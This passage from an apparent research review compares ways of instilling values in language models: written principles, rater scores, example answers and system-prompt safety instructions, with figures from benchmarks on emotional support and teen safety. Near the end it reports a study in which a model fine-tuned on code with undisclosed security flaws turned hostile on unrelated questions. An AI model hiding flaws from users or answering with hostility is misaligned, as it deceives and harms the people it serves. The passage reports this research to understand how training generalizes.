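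The meaning of a principle can also change. Spizzirri gives the example of a chatbot that must get a user's consent. It may do so every time, but the consent means less if the user has come to trust the chatbot through an emotional bond. Spizzirri thinks principles become dangerous when developers stop revising them, so regular updates answer part of the objection.

These arguments show that a document can't replace judgment, but not that principles work worse than ratings, which have the same problem. A rater who chooses the frank answer over the comforting one has also weighed two values, and the recorded choice doesn't identify them. In the savings question, a principle of supporting agency would at least favor an answer that leaves the user better able to decide, even if another answer looks neater.

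Example answers are the main source of the values that models express, and they avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to name or score the quality they show. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in medicine, a model trained to imitate the example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 before training and 26.0 after training on added points. It also scored higher on the rubrics than the model trained on them.

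In a larger version of the model, however, imitation lowered accuracy on a difficult science test by 12 points, while rubric training raised it by about 7. Imitation also moves the judgment to an earlier stage, since somebody has to write or choose the examples. That may be worthwhile, because an expert can spend hours on one example answer but not on each of 153,600 answers.

### Improvement in values that nobody scored

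Developers train models on broad principles hoping the models will apply them to situations that training never covered. A fair test of this would measure a value that the training neither named nor scored, but few experiments come close to doing so.

One of the best examples comes from preference training rather than principles. Ariel and Laban compared public versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training, using scenarios in which a distressed user also faced a practical obstacle. The base model gave displaced answers 52.3% of the time, and so did the version trained on demonstrations. After preference training with DPO, the rate fell to 13.8%. The developers released these versions before the displacement benchmark existed, so they can't have trained on its scores.

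This counts against the easy-to-judge account, under which one might expect preference training to favor warmth over substance. Across 15 models, those ranked higher in Chatbot Arena's public votes also tended to have lower displacement rates. But displacement is closely related to ordinary helpfulness, and raters can often see that an answer contains no practical help. The value may have improved because it was correlated with one that raters rewarded. Also, AI judges scored the OLMo-2 versions, and such judges agreed with people less on displacement than on any other scale.

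Offering unwanted solutions has been a more persistent failure than offering comfort in place of practical help. The leading models offered solutions in 8.2% of answers to users who wanted only comfort, but offered comfort instead of help in 2.6% of answers to users who needed practical help. A model can get better at giving help without learning to recognize when a person doesn't want any.

The adolescent-safety study was a weaker test of principles because it put them in the chatbots' instructions instead of their training. Mock and colleagues based these instructions on OpenAI's principles for users under 18. They told 18 chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, and to avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence. Across all the criteria, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%.

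The improvement was uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. With the instructions, chatbots still failed the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60% of cases. The instructions worked best on behavior that they explicitly discouraged. Even on emotional dependence, many chatbots only partly succeeded, with the share that fully met the criterion rising from about 4% to about 18%. A model trained on the same principles might generalize better, but this experiment can't show this.

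Training on broad principles has had some success. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a list of specific principles with a single one, roughly "do what is best for humanity". They report that the largest models learned to avoid several harmful traits that the principle did not mention, such as a stated desire for power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

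The effects of narrow training can also spread in a harmful direction. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have generalized from the apparent intention behind the examples rather than from the flawed code itself.

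This gives some reason to think a model could learn honesty or concern for users from examples that show the motive clearly, even if no rater could score the result. But the researchers knew the traits in both experiments had spread because those traits are fairly easy to recognize once they appear. A similar test for long-term welfare would need the kind of later evidence that hindsight feedback tries to provide.
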